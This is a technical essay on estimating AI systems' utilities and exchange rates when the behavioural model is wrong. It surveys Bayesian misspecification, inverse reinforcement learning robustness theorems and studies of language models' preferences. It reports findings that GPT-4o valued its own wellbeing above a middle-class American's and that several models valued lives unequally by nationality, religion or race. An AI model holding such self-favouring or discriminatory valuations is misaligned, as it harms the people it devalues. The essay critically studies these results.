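Bayesian researchers start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and update it on the AI's answers to get a posterior. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior from a wrong model concentrates near the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With plenty of data, Bayesian inference therefore leads to the same pseudo-true value as maximum likelihood. A well-chosen prior won't prevent this, because its influence fades as the data accumulate. Jewson points out that the effect of the model's error generally persists.

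A 95 per cent credible interval contains 95 per cent of the posterior probability. When the model is right and the sample is large, it also contains the true weight in about 95 per cent of repeated tests. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that this guarantee fails if the model is wrong. The posterior is still approximately normal, but its variance is 1/(H × n), whereas the variance of the estimate across repeated tests is V/(H² × n). If V is twice H, the 95 per cent interval is too narrow and contains even the pseudo-true value only 83 per cent of the time. If V is half of H, the interval is too wide and contains that value more than 99 per cent of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) adds that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level. Tempered posteriors,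 which give the data less influence than Bayes' rule does, can partly correct intervals that are too narrow.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of how extreme the overconfidence can be. Suppose a model allows only two possibilities, that an AI picks option A 20 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time. The AI actually picks at random, with a 50 per cent chance of A, so both possibilities are equally wrong. If it picks A 55 times out of 100, each of the ten extra choices of A multiplies the odds in favour of "80 per cent" by four. A researcher who began with even odds would then favour "80 per cent" by about a million to one. About 37 per cent of such samples are at least this uneven, in one direction or the other.

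Grünwald and van Ommen's main example is more troubling because the posterior stays away from the pseudo-true value even in fairly large samples. They generated data in which a numerical outcome depended on 4 of 50 features, each with a weight of 0.1. A coin toss decided whether each data point was an ordinary noisy observation or had every feature and the outcome set to exactly zero. Their linear model wrongly assumed equal noise everywhere, but it allowed the right weights, which also minimised the divergence. The zero points lie exactly on the right line, so they look harmless.

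Standard Bayesian inference favoured models with many irrelevant features, predicted new outcomes badly and overestimated its own accuracy. These problems went away only in very large samples, and required even more data with 100 features than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the problems would never go away with an unlimited number of features. When they gave every observation the same noise level, the same method worked very well with either 50 or 100 features.

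The trouble arises because a Bayesian prediction averages over many sets of weights. Their predictions nearly agree when all features are zero and disagree elsewhere. The average is therefore confident at the zero points and uncertain elsewhere, which imitates the unequal noise that no single version of the model allows. Bayesian updating favors this average because it matches the noise better, even though many of the weights in it are wrong.

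Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose data that would cause problems, and they say further study is needed to learn whether real data behave this way. They also modelled numerical outcomes rather than choices. Asking a language model to rate outcomes with dozens of features, and recording every refusal as a zero, might produce data with a similar pattern. The risk is probably smaller in studies with few features, such as the hotel study, because the damage in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments grew with the number of features.

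### Omitted features and unequal noise

In ordinary linear regression, leaving out a relevant feature does not bias the other weights if the feature is uncorrelated with the rest. Discrete choice models lack this protection, as Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, showed. The effect of the missing feature becomes part of the noise. Since the model fixes the scale of the noise, the remaining weights have to shrink. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces their argument and gives the factor by which they shrink:

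λ = 1 / √(1 + w² × var(x) / σ²)

Here w is the weight on the missing feature x, and σ² is the variance of the original noise. In Cramer's simulations, the missing feature contributed as much variance as the noise, so the formula predicts a factor of about 0.7. The estimates of the remaining weight, whose true value was 1, averaged 0.66. They fell slightly below the prediction because the combined noise no longer had the shape that the logit model assumes.

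Omitting an unrelated feature shrinks every remaining weight by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. An AI's estimated willingness to pay for club access should therefore be much the same whether or not the researchers' model includes an unrelated feature such as the minibar. The average effect of a feature on the choice probabilities also hardly changed in Cramer's simulations. The raw weights would differ, however, which is another reason not to compare them between studies.

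Ratios do change if the missing feature is related to one in the model. Researchers can prevent this among the features they list by varying each one independently, but a language model may also infer features that the prompt leaves out. Suppose a hotel assistant has a true weight of −1 on price but treats a higher price as a sign of better quality, which adds 0.4 to utility for each unit of price. The fitted weight on price is then −0.6. Every estimate of willingness to pay divides by this weight, so each is two thirds too high as a measure of how the assistant trades features against money when quality stays the same.

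Unequal noise can distort the ratios between estimated weights even when no feature is missing. The weights in a discrete choice model are generally inconsistent (they converge to the wrong values) if noise varies between questions but the model assumes it is constant. Suppose an AI that schedules hospital staff gives equal weight to an hour of patients' waiting and an hour of nurses' overtime. Half the questions compare schedules that differ only in waiting time, and the other half only in overtime. The questions about waiting are longer and more confusing, which makes the AI's answers to them twice as noisy. A logit model with a single noise scale fits these answers perfectly with a weight of 0.5 on waiting and 1 on overtime, so the AI appears to value patients' time half as much as nurses' time. Questions that trade waiting against overtime would avoid this error, because the same noise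 would then affect both weights.

### When a wrong model gives usable answers

Researchers often report pseudo-true values as if they were the true ones. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson ask what someone would have to believe for this to be reasonable. They set sampling error aside by assuming that the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly. In the class of priors they study, a Bayesian becomes certain of the pseudo-true value only by assuming beforehand that the model's errors are negligible and that larger ones are extremely improbable. If the Bayesian allows even a tiny probability that the errors come from a broader distribution, any misfit in the data removes this certainty.

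One proposed confidence interval widens as the model fits worse. It assumes no limit on the size of the model's errors, but it assumes that errors in every direction are equally likely, in a technical sense that depends on how the researchers weight the data. Suppose the health-programme AI chooses between treating N patients and a fixed alternative that it values as much as treating one. When N is 1, 10 and 100, the log odds of choosing to treat the N patients are 0, 2.3 and 4.6. A straight line in N, fitted to these points with equal weights, predicts log odds of 2.8 at 50 patients. That is a probability of 94 per cent, while the true probability is 98 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the log odds runs from −7.8 to 13.4, which covers almost the full range of probabilities. The interval is this wide because the line fits badly and because three points leave only one spare observation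 from which to judge the misfit. With two levels of N there would be no spare observation, and the method could not produce an interval.

A more encouraging result applies when researchers need only some parts of the model to be right. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, imagine an oracle that knows the true process but must use a single set of parameters from the researcher's model to answer every question about the effects of one variable, such as price. The oracle can answer all of these questions approximately correctly if some set of parameters gets the effects of price approximately right, even if the model badly misrepresents the effects of the other variables (controls).

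In practice, researchers don't know the true process, so they also need a condition that Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call strong exclusion. Roughly, enough of the variation they use to estimate the effect of price must be unrelated to the controls. In simulations of beer demand, only estimators that met this condition performed well across the cases where the model was wrong about the controls. Economists can find the condition hard to meet because they rarely set prices, but people who test an AI can set every listed feature independently.

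Independent variation is still not enough for an ordinary logit model. The models in the economists' analysis include an unobserved term for each market, which can absorb errors in how the model treats the controls. A logit model fitted to an AI's individual answers has no such term, so the weight on money fell to 0.0031 in the three-level example even though the savings varied independently of the patient numbers. The researchers could fix this by replacing the assumption that every patient adds the same amount with a separate constant for each pair of patient numbers (1 against 10, and 10 against 100). The model would then fit, and the weight on money would return to 0.01. Each constant would be 2.303, so the AI would give up about 230 dollars to go from 1 patient to 10, and about another 230 to go from 10 to 100.

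## How far a small modelling error can move an inferred reward

Every model of an AI's choices is at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, researchers can start with a rough model and improve it. Otherwise, a model that is right about almost everything could still lead them to badly misjudge what the AI values. For inverse reinforcement learning, researchers have proved in some settings that small model errors have only small effects, and in others that they can have large ones. These results differ mainly because they allow different reward functions.

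### What makes a model robust

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which modelling errors leave the inferred reward with the same best policy as the true reward, or with the same ranking of all policies. That test doesn't distinguish a slight change in the ranking from a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the inferred and true rewards instead.

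As before, f is the behavioural model that the researchers assume, and g is the process that really produced the behaviour. Given a distance d between reward functions and a number ε, the model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
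4. f and g are different models.

The first condition means that the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true one. The second requires that f would also work if it were correct, which excludes models that succeed only by luck. The third ensures that the researchers never see behaviour that is impossible under their model. The conditions must hold for every reward function under consideration, so robustness fails if even one reward function violates them.

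### Comparing rewards by the policies they rank

Euclidean distance, the length of the difference between two reward functions, is the simplest way to compare them but a poor measure of how much the preferences they imply differ. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing the agent's preferences. A reward function with tiny values is very close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

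Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead. They first replace each reward function with the shortest one that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn it into. They then divide each result by its length, so that scale no longer matters, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two. The STARC distance is 0 if the reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

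For a one-off choice, the first step just subtracts the average value from every option. Suppose a triage system's true values are 2 for sending a patient to hospital, 1 for sending them to a clinic and 0 for sending them home. Inferred values of 20, 10 and 0 are at a distance of 0 from the truth, and values of 0, 1 and 2 are at a distance of 1. Values of 1, 2 and 0, which swap the two best options, are at a distance of 0.5. Skalse and Abate describe rewards that far apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. Their description is a little loose, because by their formula orthogonal rewards, such as 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, are 0.71 apart.

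The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards also limits how much damage a wrong reward can do. Suppose someone replaces an agent's policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. The worst-case loss is also at least some smaller multiple of the distance, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible.

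### Errors that the logit model tolerates

Assuming the wrong amount of noise does not change the inferred ranking. If an agent follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and the researchers assume β = 2, they infer rewards half as large as the true ones, so the STARC distance is 0. The same holds for the noise parameter in the maximum-causal-entropy model. But the result applies only to agents with a single noise level, which excludes an AI like the hospital scheduler, which was noisier on some questions than on others.

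Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model also identifies the best policy under any choice rule in which the agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the best ones most often. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0, and an agent picks the best one 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. A logit model with β = 1 correctly puts the best option first, 2.1 ahead of the others, but treats the options worth 9 and 0 as equally good. The model recovers the full ranking only if the researchers' sole mistake is the noise level. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors, because it cannot determine the full ranking even when it is right.

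For any other kind of error, the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to an agent's real process exactly when, for every reward function the agent might have, it behaves like a Boltzmann agent with a reward within ε of that function. Researchers can't easily check this condition, so Skalse and Abate also examined some particular errors.

### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that an inferred reward can be far from correct even when the AI's real choice probabilities are always within a small distance of those the behavioural model predicts. This result applies to any continuous model, meaning one in which small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous.

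The proof relies on agents that are nearly indifferent. Under the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, an AI that values option A 0.02 more than option B picks A 50.5 per cent of the time, and an AI with the opposite preference picks it 49.5 per cent of the time. The two behave almost identically, but their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Weakening the preference can make their behaviour arbitrarily similar.

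Considering only rewards above some minimum size does not avoid this, because a reward can be large even when the preference it represents is weak. Utilities of 100.02 and 100 lead to the same choices as utilities of 0.02 and 0. In sequences of choices, potential shaping can also make a reward larger without changing the choices.

A minimum gap in value between the options helps. If an AI values one of two options at least 1 more than the other, it picks that option at least 73 per cent of the time, so an error of a few percentage points cannot reverse the inferred preference. For simple choices, the theorem therefore mainly matters for weights close to zero. Exchange rates that divide by such weights can even change sign when the AI's answers change slightly. This could have happened to Gemini's willingness to pay when the hotel guest's company was paying.

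### Wrong discount rates

In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that no standard model is sure to identify the best policy if the researchers assume a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. They expected that nearly correct values would still lead to a similar ranking. A year later, they showed that this is not guaranteed, because the models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however small the error.

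The result for discounting follows from potential shaping, which adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. This has no effect on an agent whose discount factor is γ₁. Now suppose that an agent with discount factor γ₂ passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It gains γ₁Φ(s₁) when it enters s₁ and loses Φ(s₁) when it leaves one step later. Because of discounting, that loss counts as γ₂Φ(s₁), so the net effect is (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s₁). The same happens at each later state, and the total discounted reward changes by

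−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The rest vanishes if the two discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, are equal. Otherwise it acts as a bonus or penalty for visiting states where Φ is large. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, it can outweigh the original reward even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal.

In the example of the coding agent that can run tests before it submits its work, suppose the real discount factor is 0.90 but the researchers assume 0.91. They see that the agent usually submits at once and infer a reward function that favours doing so by 2. Under their assumption, they could add 910 to the reward for running the tests and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the submission that follows, and the new reward function would fit the agent's behaviour equally well. But at the real discount factor, the later loss counts as only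 900. This leaves a bonus of 10 for running the tests, so the new reward function favours testing by about 8.

The true reward may also have this structure. Suppose that running the tests gives the agent a reward of −899 and submitting tested work gives it 1,000 one step later. Testing then has a net value of 1 at a discount factor of 0.90, and −9 at 0.89. If the agent's discount factor is 0.90 but researchers assume 0.89, they will infer from its behaviour that testing is slightly worthwhile, even though the true reward makes testing a clear mistake at 0.89.

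The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing a reward that consists only of shaping at the agent's real discount factor with the negative of that reward. Neither affects the agent's behaviour, so the researchers see the same behaviour in both cases and infer the same reward. At any other discount factor, the two true rewards rank policies in opposite orders and are 1 apart, so no single inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both.

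### Wrong dynamics

The theorem about transition probabilities works similarly, with S′-redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose an agent's request succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but the researchers assume 51 per cent. They could add 490 to the reward for success and subtract 510 from the reward for failure without changing the expected reward under their assumption. At the real success rate, the same change lowers the expected reward by 10. Skalse and Abate prove that an error about one action in one state is enough to break the guarantee.

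They also describe an agent on a grid whose floor is either firm or slippery. On the slippery floor, an attempt to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 for each of those three moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. The average reward is 1 under both, so the agent tries equally hard to go right. On a firm floor, where it always moves straight, the agent would go right under the first reward function and avoid going right under the second.

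These theorems concern what could happen for some reward function, and most of the examples need very large rewards that nearly cancel out. An IRL method that prefers small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return such rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that their analysis is worst-case and suggest restricting it to a set of likely rewards. If the true reward is in this set with 95 per cent probability, the method only returns rewards from the set, and the model is ε-robust within it, then the inferred reward is within ε of the true one at least 95 per cent of the time.

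Restricting which rewards are possible can remove the problem altogether. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition in the environment has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the agent's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction. A convention that always gives a unique answer is not enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

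### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also began with a negative result but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that a list of parameters θ, such as utility weights, determines the reward, and measure error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. If actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of observed actions, an agent that is almost identical to the assumed model but leads to a huge error in the inferred θ.

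In an example from Hong and colleagues, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines whether it prefers low or high numbers. The researchers see it pick 1 and infer that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the agent greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that the agent's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the agent's bias has to match the observed data exactly.

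Their positive result assumes that the model is strongly log-concave. This means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. They then prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the assumed policy from the real one at the true θ, averaged over the states the agent visits.

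With unlimited data, the fitted parameters minimise the wrong model's divergence. This divergence is D at the true parameters and cannot be negative, so the average log-likelihood is at most D higher at the fitted parameters than at the true ones. But the log-likelihood falls by at least (c/2) × r² at a distance r from the fitted parameters, where it peaks. The true parameters therefore cannot be further than √(2D/c) from the fitted ones. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the error is at most 0.45. Halving D lowers this limit by only 29 per cent, because the limit is proportional to the square root of D.

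Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is "a rather opaque condition" and that nobody has shown it to hold in typical cases. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate also object that the squared distance between parameters can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the proof assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL.

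That last assumption explains most of the disagreement. Potential shaping has no effect on behaviour at the assumed discount factor, so if the reward parameters can represent it, the log-likelihood is flat in some directions. Then c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate's proofs use these flat directions, while Hong and colleagues assume there are none. Both results are correct, and which one is relevant to a study depends on whether its reward function has few enough parameters, and its data enough variety, to leave no flat directions.

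Even then, the guarantee can be weak. Hong and colleagues prove that an error in the discount factor adds at most a proportional amount to D, but the multiplier is large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula allows a divergence of up to 4.4. A model with that divergence could assign a probability of only about 1 per cent to an action the agent always takes.

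The errors were much smaller in their simulations. Agents crossed grids containing lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, and 30 per cent of moves went astray. Some agents underestimated that risk and others discounted the future too heavily. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The researchers also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, trained a policy to imitate them, and inferred the landing pad's location from that policy's behaviour. The estimates improved steadily as the assumed model became more like the imitation policy. However, each test had only one unknown number, so shaping could not make one reward look like another.

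*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) allows more unknowns. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the researchers observe the agent under several different dynamics. They ignore directions in which the data carry no information about the weights, and choose each new environment to reveal what the earlier ones left uncertain. If the agent does not behave as the model assumes, for instance because the assumed noise level is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of the assumed optimum. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of gradual decline in accuracy is impossible for unrestricted rewards.

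### Treating a short-sighted agent as a noisy one

Errors in practice may be large. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated agents with various biases and tested what happens when an observer treats them all as Boltzmann-rational. One experiment used twenty random environments with ten states each. Three states per environment had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer began by giving all 64 equal probability and updated by Bayes' rule after watching the agent.

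The Boltzmann assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the data and keep the original probabilities, because a wrong model can make the observer confident in the wrong reward. The score was the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, which is 4.2 for a probability of 1 in 64 and 6.9 for 1 in 1,000.

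In a small grid example, an agent that plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a second reward is too far away to enter its plans. The observer assumes a Boltzmann agent, which would probably go there only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. The observer therefore concludes that the agent values the two about equally, when it may value the distant one far more.

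In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused heavy discounting and a limited planning horizon, which are both kinds of short-sightedness. When the observer had the correct model, some biases made the agent's behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly whichever reward they had, so an observer learned almost nothing about it. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about the reward.

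Chan and colleagues used few candidate rewards, so their results provide little evidence about the extreme cases in Skalse and Abate's theorems. But the results do show that a wrong assumption about planning can seriously mislead researchers even outside those cases.

### One-off choices and longer tasks

Most studies of language models' utility weights put each question in a separate conversation. The theorem about discounting does not apply to these studies, because it requires that an agent's actions affect which state comes next. Skalse and Abate explain that otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

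The theorem about dynamics can apply to a single choice with uncertain results, but only if the reward function is flexible enough. In the diagnosis example, the researchers assume the same two costs for every patient. If the AI switches at a reported probability of 0.20 but is acting on 0.21, the true cost ratio is 3.8 and the inferred one is 4. The same 0.01 error matters more for rare diseases, since thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to ratios of 99 and 49. If the costs could differ freely between patients and results, the error in the inferred reward would again have no limit.

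The results about noise and near-indifference hold for one-off choices, and so does the argument behind Hong and colleagues' bound, at least for logit models with additive utility. The log-likelihood of these models is concave in the weights, and the argument requires it to curve only on average across the questions. The amount of curvature depends on the study's design. For a choice between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first option. This is 0.25 for a balanced question and about 0.01 for one that the AI answers the same way 99 per cent of the time. Questions with one-sided answers therefore give little protection against modelling errors, and researchers who test language models can choose more balanced ones.

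Small modelling errors can distort the inferred reward more when an agent acts over many steps, even if the reward has only a few parameters. Suppose an AI is indifferent between avoiding a cost now and gaining a benefit four steps later, and its discount factor is 0.99. Researchers who assume 0.98 will overestimate the weight on the benefit, relative to the cost, by 4 per cent. If the benefit comes fifty steps later, the true ratio of the benefit's weight to the cost's is 1.65, but the researchers will infer 2.75, an error of 66 per cent.

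## When the AI has no single utility function of the assumed form

Skalse and Abate, like Hong and colleagues, assume that the AI has a true reward function. A language model may not have one. Its choices may follow priorities that no weights can express, its values may change with the context, or its answers may come from a mixture of rankings. Researchers can still fit a utility function of the assumed form in these cases, but the AI has no such function for the estimates to approximate.

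### The case for a single utility function

The best-known evidence that language models have utility functions comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, and averaged the answers over the two orders. This treats a language model that always answers "A" as indifferent, which is a disputed interpretation. An algorithm selected about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, favouring outcomes that had few comparisons so far and pairs whose estimated utilities were close. The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. This Thurstonian model assumes much less than an additive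 utility does, because it needs no list of features.

GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome it preferred in 92.0 per cent of the pairs held back from fitting, while the same procedure applied to random answers scored 50.3 per cent. Accuracy was higher for language models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest language models showed cycles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. More capable language models also came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its possible results.

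Two further tests went beyond the forced choices. In the first, the researchers trained linear probes, which predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations. The probes predicted choices little better than chance for a language model with one billion parameters, but almost as well as the fitted utilities for one with 70 billion. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that the language model uses it when choosing. In the second, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the language model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest language models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

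These results are good evidence that large language models rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked this way. But the accuracy score measures only how often the fitted utilities correctly predict which of two outcomes the model prefers. A fit can score 92 per cent and still have large errors in the differences in utility between outcomes, and exchange rates depend on those differences.

### How fragile the exchange rates are

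To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good, for example the number of people from a given country whose lives are saved. They then fitted a curve to the utilities of each good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the quantity, the slope a_X measures how much the quantity matters, and the intercept b_X is the utility of a single unit. If two goods have the same slope a, then N units of X are worth as much as M units of Y when

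M / N = exp( (b_X − b_Y) / a )

For GPT-4o, this method gave a rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Because of the exponential, small changes in the fitted curves produce large changes in the exchange rate. With a = 0.5, increasing the intercept gap from 1.15 to 1.50 doubles the rate from 10 to 20. If every utility has a variance of 1, the same increase would raise how often the AI chooses to save one Japanese person over one American only from 79 to 86 per cent.

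The exchange rate also depends on the slope. An AI with a = 0.5 is surprisingly insensitive to the number of lives, and would save ten Americans over one American only 79 per cent of the time. If the slope were 1 and the intercept gap stayed at 1.15, the rate would fall from 10 to 3.2. A rate of 10 can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities or from weak sensitivity to the number of lives. If the slopes differ, there is no single rate. With a slope of 0.5 for Japanese lives, 0.6 for American lives and the same gap, one Japanese life is worth 6.8 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 315, or 3.2 each.

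Mazeika and colleagues left out any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just inside that limit misses its points by about 0.22 on average, and an error of 0.22 in the intercept gap would change the rate by a factor of 1.6 (again with a = 0.5). Because of the cut-off, the published rates cover only the goods for which the assumed form worked. The researchers similarly excluded language models whose choices between money now and money later gave no consistent discount curve.

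They checked that the utilities were stable by asking the questions in seven languages, adding typing errors, changing the labels of the options and placing the questions after long passages of code. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated, but that is only weak evidence that the exchange rates are stable. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1 and two versions correlate at 0.98, a typical outcome moves by 0.2 between versions. If the curve for Japanese lives moved up by 0.2 and the curve for American lives moved down by 0.2, the exchange rate between them would change by a factor of 2.2.

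### Priorities that allow no trade-off

An exchange rate assumes that enough of one good makes up for a loss of another. Suppose an AI that plans a hospital's spending always picks the plan with fewer deaths and considers cost only to break ties. Researchers offer it savings of up to $1 million for accepting one more death, and it always refuses. Any weight above $1 million per death fits these choices. If they raise the offers to $10 million, it still refuses, and any weight above $10 million fits. The researchers can infer only a lower bound, which rises with the largest offer they make.

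The problem is harder to notice when the AI makes mistakes. If it errs in 2 per cent of its choices, a logit model returns finite weights, which imply a specific number of dollars per death. But the AI would not knowingly accept another death for any sum, so that number reflects its mistakes and the range of savings on offer.

Thresholds cause a different error. An AI might play a game in which some moves earn points but carry a stated level of pain from 1 to 10, and take the move with the most points unless its pain is 6 or higher. It would give up no points to reduce the pain from 5 to 1, but any number of points to reduce it from 6 to 5. An additive utility assigns the same point value to every one-level reduction in pain, which is wrong for all of them.

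*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends an earlier study of language models in a game of this kind to trade-offs designed for AI systems. It sorts their behaviour into four patterns: adaptive trade-offs, thresholds, weak trade-offs and no trade-off. Coherent preferences were rare, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that current systems have unified preferences. A single exchange rate makes sense only for the adaptive pattern, so researchers need to identify the pattern before they report a rate. Gemini's choices for the student in the hotel study fit the no-trade-off pattern.

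### Values that change with the context

Suppose a travel assistant treats an hour saved as worth $60 when the user mentions a meeting, and $15 otherwise. Researchers who pool both kinds of request will estimate a rate somewhere in between, which is wrong for both. They can solve this by estimating a separate weight for each context, but only if they know which parts of the context matter.

The exchange rates between lives depended heavily on the wording of the question. The original question asked GPT-4o to compare two pieces of news, such as 600 Christians being saved from a terminal illness and 500 Muslims being saved from one. A commenter on a web forum reran the published code, then added to each option that the people in the other option would die. This change reduced GPT-4o's rate from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate between Christian and atheist lives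 from 5.9 to 1.4. Under both wordings, GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives most, then Japanese lives, then American lives.

Mazeika replied that the team had intended the question to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news. The longer wording describes different states, so the utilities need not match. This is a fair defence of the utilities, but it weakens the interpretation of the exchange rates, because a preference between two pieces of news may reflect more than a preference between two lives. For example, news that someone has been saved may also carry information about health care in that person's country. Mazeika also reported that the rates move much closer to 1 when the models reason before answering, and agreed that the models do not have one utility function for all circumstances.

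The commenter also objected to fitting the utilities and the curves in separate stages, because the first stage sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Such errors add noise to the curves. Mazeika replied that separate stages let researchers test whether the utilities follow a logarithmic curve, which a single stage would have to assume. Both points seem right, and researchers could run the analysis both ways.

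A later replication applied the original method to newer language models and again found large differences between groups, so the unequal rates were not peculiar to GPT-4o. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates, the life of a white person was worth about an eighteenth of the life of a South Asian person, while Grok 4 Fast treated racial groups almost equally. But at least some of these rates depend on the connotations of words. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, although the two terms describe largely the same people.

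The context of a choice also includes the alternative. If every outcome has one utility, making an outcome better should not make an AI less likely to choose it over the same alternative. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this on outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, by varying one property, such as the depth of a recession. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, 100 of these ladders were kept. Every version was compared with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, using 16 configurations of language models with reasoning on or off.

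The language models picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Their choices between a step and an outside statement were much less orderly. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gave a sequence of seven win rates, and on average only 59.5 per cent of these sequences never fell as the outcome improved. A model might prefer a mild recession to a moderate one, yet choose the moderate one over a national carbon tax more often than it chose the mild one over the same tax.

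This measure is strict, since one small dip fails a sequence. Curves that only rose or only fell still fitted the win rates closely (an average R² of 0.93), and knowing the step helped to predict held-out choices for about 95 per cent of the ladders. The measure is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, at 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its sequences showed a statistically reliable trend, so at least a fifth passed without showing one. These sequences may lack a reliable trend because the outside statement was far better or far worse than every step, but they are weak evidence of a stable utility.

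Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger language models are more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1 per cent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 68 per cent for life and species and 38 per cent for personal freedom, although these averages cover only four and three ladders respectively.

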